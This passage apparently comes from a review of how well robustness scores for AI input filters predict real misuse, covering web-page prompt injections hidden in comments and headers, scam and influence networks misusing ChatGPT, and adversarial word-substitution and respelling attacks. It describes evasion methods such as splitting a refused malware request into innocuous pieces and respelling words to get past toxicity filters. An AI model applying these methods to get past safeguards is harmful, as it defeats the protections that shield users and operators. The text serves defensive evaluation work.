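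Hiding the instructions was again the main technique. About 70 per cent of them were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments in the code. About half of all the instructions were in headers, which a web server sends before the page. An assistant given only the page's text would not receive the headers, so an application can avoid many planted instructions by discarding everything a human visitor would not see.

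Stripping a page down to plain text can make the remaining instructions more effective. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injected instructions. Some smaller models followed them up to 8 per cent of the time when they received plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent, probably because the models could detect that the instruction was in an odd place. A developer who cleans pages for the filter should therefore check whether the cleaned version also makes the main model more likely to follow injected instructions.

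Google scanned the same archive and found mostly pranks, attempts at search promotion, efforts to deter AI systems, and requests to add useful context to summaries. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but they looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google saw little sign of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. The number of malicious instructions rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so this could be a rise from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive also leaves out most social media.

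Both scans started by searching for known phrases, which limits what they can show about technique. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of the instructions were commands to drop the model's current task, but many of their search phrases were themselves such commands. Both scans would probably have missed a line on the kettle page written like an ordinary refund policy, and nobody knows how common such lines are.

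### What people ask chatbots to do

People who misuse a chatbot directly can type whatever they like, so they don't need to hide text from a human reader. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had acted against more than 40 networks of users since February 2024. Many of their requests fell into what OpenAI calls a gray zone, meaning they could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Examples include translating a text, changing code and building a website.

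In one case, an operator connected with Russian-speaking criminal groups wanted help with malicious software. After the model refused the direct requests, the operator asked for separate pieces of code that also have legitimate uses, and probably put them together elsewhere. This is a real example of the divided task that Glukhov and colleagues describe in theory. According to OpenAI, the model gave the operator nothing that was not already publicly available.

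Scammers often did not need to divide the task. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for men in Indonesia. Its members used ChatGPT to write advertisements and romantic messages, and to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. A few users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Another network posed as law firms that could recover money for fraud victims. It asked most often for translations, but also had the model produce fake membership cards for a lawyers' association.

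Later reports describe similar methods. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) describes a Cambodian operation that used ChatGPT to translate messages, support invented identities and keep records of its workers' debts. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* describes Iranian accounts that used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. The invented journalists were meant to deceive editors and readers, not the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026) reports a Russian case from August 2026 in which the users hid their location with VPNs, which route a connection through another computer but don't change the text being sent.

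An input filter that reads one message at a time is unlikely to catch most of these requests. If a scammer asks for an Indonesian translation of "Your account will be active once we receive the deposit", the request looks just like one from an honest business. The filter lets the original wording through, so the scammer has no reason to change it, and making the filter more robust to altered words would not help. OpenAI looks for patterns in what accounts do over time and also gets help from outside. It investigated the operation described in Help Net Security's report after a tip from WhatsApp.

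Some users altered the model's output to get it past suspicious readers and antivirus programs, rather than ChatGPT's filters. One scam network removed long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. Several groups developing malicious software asked for changes that would make their code harder to recognise.

None of these cases involves an attacker swapping words for synonyms to get past an input filter. This is good evidence that much misuse doesn't require synonym swapping, but weaker evidence that nobody does it, because a scan for known phrases misses text reworded to avoid them, and providers can report only the attackers they notice.

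### When a refusal does not stop the harm

In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. The model refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concludes that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned AI models that the teams ran on their own computers.

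A red-team exercise would correctly count the first request as a failed attack on the model, but the refusal did not prevent the campaign because the user had other tools. The campaign seems to have achieved little anyway. OpenAI found videos with only a handful of views, and most of the posts it found got no response. In another operation, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the accounts seems to have mattered more than the text.

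The kitchen shop is in a better position, because only its own assistant can issue its refunds. If the filter stops a request for an improper refund, the customer can't get the money from another company's chatbot. Blocking misuse is therefore more valuable when the attacker needs something only the application can provide.

### Harm to ordinary users

False alarms on live systems are harder to document than attacks. When a filter blocks a harmless question, the user may rephrase it or leave, and the operator may never learn of the mistake. The best public figures are often aggregates, such as the 0.05 per cent refusal rate of Anthropic's production classifiers. That rate doesn't show whose messages the classifiers refused or how many refusals were mistakes.

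In the part of the résumé study's sample that both detectors processed, about 110 of the 793 résumés flagged by the rule-based detector were false positives. The false positive rate was only about 0.2 per cent, but roughly one flagged applicant in seven had done nothing wrong. The causes included decorative text, fragments of watermarks, and unusual headers and footers. HireEZ now uses both detectors in its products, so what an employer does with a flag matters. Akdemir and Levy would rather make an injection ineffective than punish the applicant, who may be desperate for work or may have used a tool that added the text without permission.

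Keyword rules did much worse on web pages. In Khodayari and colleagues' search of Common Crawl, 57 per cent of the matches were harmless, and 714 of the 999 sites with a match had no confirmed injection. Google also found that most simple matches came from harmless pages, many of them research papers and articles about prompt injection. An assistant that blocked every match would therefore block many pages that people use to learn about the problem.

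Filters against scams could also flag potential victims. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others were using it to carry them out. A person who pastes in a suspicious message and asks whether it is genuine sends much the same words as the scammer who wrote it. If a filter flagged both kinds of request equally often, up to three-quarters of the flagged requests could come from people asking for help. The developer could reduce this share by taking into account what the user wants done with the text, although a scammer can also pretend to be a worried customer.

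People can also cause false alarms on purpose. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a campaign against Hui Bo, a government critic on the social network X. The operators claimed that they had provoked him into arguing and then filed thousands of reports accusing him of breaking X's rules. X had restricted his account by 29 November 2025, though OpenAI could not confirm that the reports were the reason. Planted text could similarly get a kitchen shop customer's account closed, so staff should be able to reverse a closure.

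### Misuse that nobody recorded

Providers see only the part of a campaign that runs on their own systems. For example, OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before. Providers also choose which cases to publish, and have an interest in showing that their models refuse obvious abuse and that their investigators catch the rest. Their evidence of harm often comes from the criminals themselves. The dating network's messages suggest that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and earning thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Outside sources sometimes provide confirmation, as the FBI did with a public warning it had issued about the fake law firms.

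A total of 40 networks is also a poor measure of how much misuse there is. OpenAI has missed about four networks if it catches nine in ten, but about 360 if it catches one in ten.

Two detection methods can give a rough idea of what both have missed. Biologists use the same approach to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. If one method finds n₁ real cases, the other finds n₂ and they have m in common, the estimated total is

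N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

In the résumé sample, the rule-based detector found about 683 real cases and the image-based detector found 558, including 517 that both found. If the detectors miss cases independently, the estimated total is 683 × 558 / 517, or about 737. Together they found about 724, so they would have missed about 13. But both look for text that a person can't see, so they probably miss many of the same résumés, and the true total is probably higher.

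The kitchen shop would have to read many of the messages that its filter passed to find the attacks it missed. In the week when the filter catches 18 of 20 attacks, the other two are among 9,882 messages that it did not flag. An employee who reads 500 of those at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two. Starting with the messages that led to refunds would be quicker, because there are far fewer of them and they include any attack that cost the shop money.

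## Direct comparisons: does a robustness score predict realistic outcomes?

A developer choosing between two filters wants to know whether the one with the better test score will let less misuse through in practice. To find out, researchers have to measure the same systems with both a convenient test and one closer to real use. Up to 2024, most such studies compared one artificial attack with another on small classifiers. Since 2025, researchers have also tried to forecast rare failures of language models from small tests.

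### Cheap inputs and realistic attacks

Before their rating study of nine attacks, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained models on unrealistic inputs that are quick to generate. They then measured the models' accuracy under slower attacks that obey the rules of each domain. The domains were text classification, the detection of traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers) and the detection of malicious Windows programs.

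For text, the fast attack was DeepWordBug, which changes characters and might turn "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic attacks were TextFooler and PWWS. For botnets, the fast attack was PGD, which changes the numbers that describe the traffic in whatever direction most increases the model's error. The result may be impossible, for example if the total bytes no longer equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The realistic attack, FENCE, keeps such totals consistent. For malicious programs, the realistic attack was AIMED, which produces files that still run. It took about 45 seconds per example, 22,650 times as long as PGD.

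The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack (TextFooler, in the case of text).

| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on cheap inputs | Trained on realistic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
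| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malicious programs (PGD) | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

On text, the unrealistic inputs gave between an eighth and a third of the improvement that TextFooler's texts gave. They worked as well as the realistic inputs on botnet traffic but hardly helped on malicious programs. Making four times as many unrealistic inputs did not improve the results for text or malicious programs.

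The perfect botnet scores call for some caution. They cover only botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would also get 100 per cent. On Rbot, the detector was little better than chance at ranking botnet traffic above normal traffic, even before the attack.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that easily generated inputs help when they move an example in the same direction and about as far as realistic ones do, and change the same features. In one botnet dataset, both attacks changed the same feature most, the bytes sent from one port. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' directions was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets, but only 0.39 for malicious programs, where the realistic attack also moved examples much further.

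These conditions do not explain why botnets and text differed. The two text attacks had similarities of 0.89 and 0.92 and moved examples about equally far, yet DeepWordBug gave only partial protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that TextFooler's texts are more varied and reach weak spots that DeepWordBug's miss. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and three domains are too few for a developer to predict whether a test that takes little computation will be enough for a prompt filter.

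The study also compares training methods rather than scoring methods, and its realistic text attacks are programs that swap synonyms. Its results do allow a small check on scores. On each text dataset, the three versions of the classifier rank in the same order under TextFooler as under PWWS. A TextFooler score can therefore predict the ranking under PWWS, but this is about the easiest prediction to make because the two attacks are very similar.

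### Alterations by people and by programs

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), 43 crowd workers did by hand what TextFooler does automatically. They replaced single words in film reviews to fool a RoBERTa classifier, while trying to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each change they saw its effect on the classifier's confidence, and colours marked the words that mattered most. The researchers then ran four attack programs on the same 170 reviews, and other people rated the results.

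| Altered by | Fooled the classifier | Kept the sentiment, if successful | Both (approximate) | Average queries, if both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |

People and programs sometimes chose to replace the same word. In a review that called a film one of the "dullest" ever, the human participant, TextFooler, PSO and BAE all replaced "dullest". The human chose "simplest" and TextFooler chose "neatest". Successful alterations by people and by programs did not differ significantly in how natural they sounded.

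The success rates were much further apart. The classifier withstood TextFooler on fewer than 1 per cent of the reviews but withstood people on about half, so a TextFooler score would have greatly overstated the danger from people swapping words by hand. People needed far fewer queries, although the figure of 11 excludes the queries the interface used to colour the words. They took nearly two hours on average for four reviews.

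Participants fooled the classifier more easily when they weren't restricted to changing single words. In a warm-up exercise, they could write any misleading review they liked, and they succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Mozes and colleagues did not analyse these reviews further, so some may not have expressed the intended sentiment. Still, a word-substitution test doesn't measure how well people can fool a classifier when they write freely.

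People who post online also alter words without being asked to. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) checked whether respellings of offensive words generated by TextBugger and DeepWordBug appear in real comments. For five common swear words, 126 of TextBugger's 244 spellings each appeared in comments by at least 50 Reddit users, but none of DeepWordBug's 31 did. For a list of more than 3,000 words, a collection of 34 million news comments contained 7.1 per cent of TextBugger's spellings and 0.27 per cent of DeepWordBug's. People often repeated letters ("dirrrty"), added hyphens or used spellings that sound the same ("republikan").

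These figures are the share of machine-made spellings that people use. The share of people's spellings that the program can produce would be more useful to a developer, because the test leaves out any spelling the program can't produce.

Le and colleagues also built an attack, ANTHRO, that draws on more than 600,000 spellings collected from online text. They ran it, DeepWordBug and TextBugger against BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for abusive language, protected by software that first removed accents, replaced look-alike characters and corrected misspellings. DeepWordBug succeeded on 1 to 4 per cent of texts, and ANTHRO on 60 to 91 per cent. A developer who tested only with DeepWordBug would have thought the system nearly invulnerable. TextBugger's success rates were closer to ANTHRO's, within about 10 percentage points on BERT and 12 to 34 points lower on RoBERTa, so a test can be informative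 even if people rarely use its exact spellings.

ANTHRO still searches for the most damaging spelling, which an ordinary commenter does not do. When Le and colleagues put human spellings into a quarter to a half of each text at random, the precision of Perspective, a widely used toxicity filter, fell from 0.95 to between 0.90 and 0.82. When they used a search that combined ANTHRO's and TextBugger's spellings, precision fell to 0.12. How the attacker chose the spellings mattered much more than whether people had ever used them.

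### When a good score is an illusion

A robustness score can also be inaccurate for the attack used to measure it. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed that a badly calibrated classifier can look robust because the attack can't use its confidence scores to guide the search.

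A classifier computes a raw number l for each label and converts these numbers into confidence scores. The conversion can include a temperature, T:

score for label c = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

Changing T never changes which label has the highest score, but a very small T pushes that score towards 1. In the earlier complaint about the kettle, TextFooler tried four replacements for "broken", and "fractured" gave the lowest complaint score. If the developer sets T to 0.01, all four scores are so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, and TextFooler has no basis for choosing "fractured" over the others. Deleting "late" doesn't visibly change the score either, so TextFooler ranks that word no higher than "kettle". The search may fail, even though "Delivery was tardy and the kettle arrived fractured" would fool this classifier just as it fooled the original.

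Raina and colleagues made DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, overconfident without changing the label it gave any text. Its accuracy on short film reviews under TextFooler rose from 17.8 to 54.4 per cent. Training can also make a model overconfident by accident. One published defence, which rescales the model's gradients during training, reached 56.5 per cent, and adding only that rescaling to ordinary training gave 47.2 per cent. Four standard kinds of adversarial training, without the rescaling, reached only 15.1 to 22.4 per cent, so a reader comparing these scores would have picked the overconfident models.

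Adjusting the temperature before running the attack fixes the problem, and most of the apparent gain disappears. This is easy for developers who can see their own classifier's raw numbers. An outside attacker who sees only rounded scores may find the search harder, but the inputs that fool the classifier still exist, and Raina and colleagues warn against counting the added difficulty as robustness.

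Certified robustness avoids the problem by replacing the search with a proof. Robin Jia and colleagues applied it to word substitution in 2019. The tester lists the permitted replacements for each word, and the method tries to prove that no combination of them changes the label.

Suppose a customer writes "Kettle arrived broken", and the list allows "jug" for "kettle", "came" for "arrived", and "cracked" or "damaged" for "broken". That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions, including the original. A simple classifier gives each word a number and labels the message a complaint if the total is above 1. If the lowest-scoring options are "jug" (0.1), "came" (0.1) and "cracked" (1.2), every version totals at least 1.4, so adding these three numbers is enough to certify all 12. Neural networks need more complicated calculations of the same kind, which can fail to certify a text that is safe.

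The certificate does not cover "Kettle arrived smashed", because "smashed" is not on the list. It also does not cover the misspelling "Kettle arrived brokn" or the rephrasing "Kettle came in pieces". A longer list would cover more messages, but it would be harder to certify and more likely to include words that change the meaning. A prompt filter's certified score applies only to changes on the list, so it is weak evidence of how the filter will handle the next attack.

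### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Recent work tries to predict failures at the scale of real use. The simplest method multiplies the failure rate in a test by the expected number of queries, so 2 failures in 10,000 test queries would predict about 200 in a million. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this calculation and finds that comparisons between models depend on the definition of failure. Failure might mean only harmful replies, or it might also include replies that fail to refuse. The calculation is also little help if the test produces no failures.

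Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get around this by estimating how close each query comes to causing a failure. A language model's replies vary, so even a query that it nearly always refuses has some small probability p of producing a harmful reply. Write Q(n) for the value of p that only one query in n reaches. The researchers found that the highest values tend to follow a power law:

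−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

They estimate C and k by fitting a straight line to −log(−log p) for the ten riskiest test queries, then extend the line to a larger n.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. As n grew tenfold, the exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in n, the riskiest query in 10,000 should have a p of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2 per cent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent. This method could therefore predict a serious risk later from a test that produced no harmful replies.

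Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler statistical method. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful reply, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings of it. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

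The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt. The "deployment" in these experiments was a larger sample of the same machine-written queries, at most 1,000 times the size of the test sample. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed to estimate p. They build an unsafe version of the model, sample its replies and correct for the difference in probability between the two models. If a harmful reply has a probability of 0.0001 in the real model and 0.1 in the unsafe one, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. The unsafe version should give that reply about 50 times in 500 samples, whereas the real model would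 probably never give it. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so a shop that rents a model through a cloud service could not use it.

Angell and colleagues also had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguard. Rewording often changed p by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, it raised the estimate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Testing a model with only one wording of each request can therefore give very misleading results.

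Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70 per cent, and the forecasts were accurate. However, they appear to have divided the rewordings at random. If so, nearly every request had versions in both groups, which makes forecasting easier than it would be for requests that nobody has thought of yet.

Forecasting was harder with real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied Jones and colleagues' method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability, on any prompt, that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050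 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

Forecasts can be too low because the test happens to lack a rare kind of input. Suppose one message in 5,000 to the kitchen shop uses a trick that the assistant handles badly. A test of 1,000 messages has an 18 per cent chance of including one, but 100,000 real messages would include about 20. Extrapolating from the ordinary messages cannot reveal the trick. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sources of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

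Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst cases fall closer to the forecast. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changes the model cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by a little less than half. They trained and tested on the same kind of prompts, so the model might still fail unpredictably on other kinds.

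Input filters probably make such forecasts harder. A blocked message can't cause harm, so the remaining risk comes from the messages that the filter misses. If most of those are unusual, a small test is likely to lack them.

### A study that would settle the question

All three forecasting experiments used held-out prompts instead of live use. To find out which tests predict real results for input filters, researchers would need to score several filters with each test and then track how they perform in a working application.

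Suppose a large retailer agrees to compare twelve filters in front of the same assistant. Testers first set each filter to the same false positive rate on the retailer's own harmless messages. To measure how well each filter withstands word substitution, they adjust its temperature and count only altered messages that still work on the assistant. They also measure its detection rate on a fixed test set and the share of red-teamers who get past it within 10 and 100 attempts. Before the filters go live, the testers publish the ranking each test predicts, so that nobody can later pick the test that happened to match the live results.

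For the first month, all twelve filters read every message, but only the retailer's existing filter can block messages. The retailer can then compare the filters on identical messages at little risk, though attackers can adapt only to the existing filter. After that month, the retailer randomly assigns each customer account to one of the twelve filters and keeps it there, so that an attacker who tries again faces the same filter. The refund tool keeps its own checks and a limit on each order, because some of the filters will be bad.

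The main outcomes are improper refunds and honest customers turned away. Staff must check for both without knowing which filter handled a message or what the result was. They review every refund and a random sample of the other messages, both blocked and unblocked. If they reviewed only flagged messages, a filter that missed every attack would appear to have received no attacks.

Such a study needs a lot of traffic. If one message in a thousand is an attack and 3 per cent of attacks end in a refund, a million messages produce about 30 improper refunds. A filter that halved this to 15 would be barely distinguishable from chance, so comparing twelve filters would take at least 12 million messages. The kitchen shop gets 10,000 messages a week, so it would need 23 years. Detecting a difference of 10 per cent would take about 25 million messages per filter, and more if a few persistent attackers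 caused most of the refunds.

The comparison also needs enough filters. With twelve, a correlation between test scores and refund losses has to be above about 0.58 to be unlikely by chance, and with five it has to be above about 0.88. To compare more filters, several companies could pool their results, which would also show whether the same test works for both an assistant that issues refunds and one that summarises documents. Developers could use word-substitution scores as a quick first check if they ranked the filters in nearly the same order as the losses, or stop running those tests if the scores added nothing to what the fixed test set already predicted.
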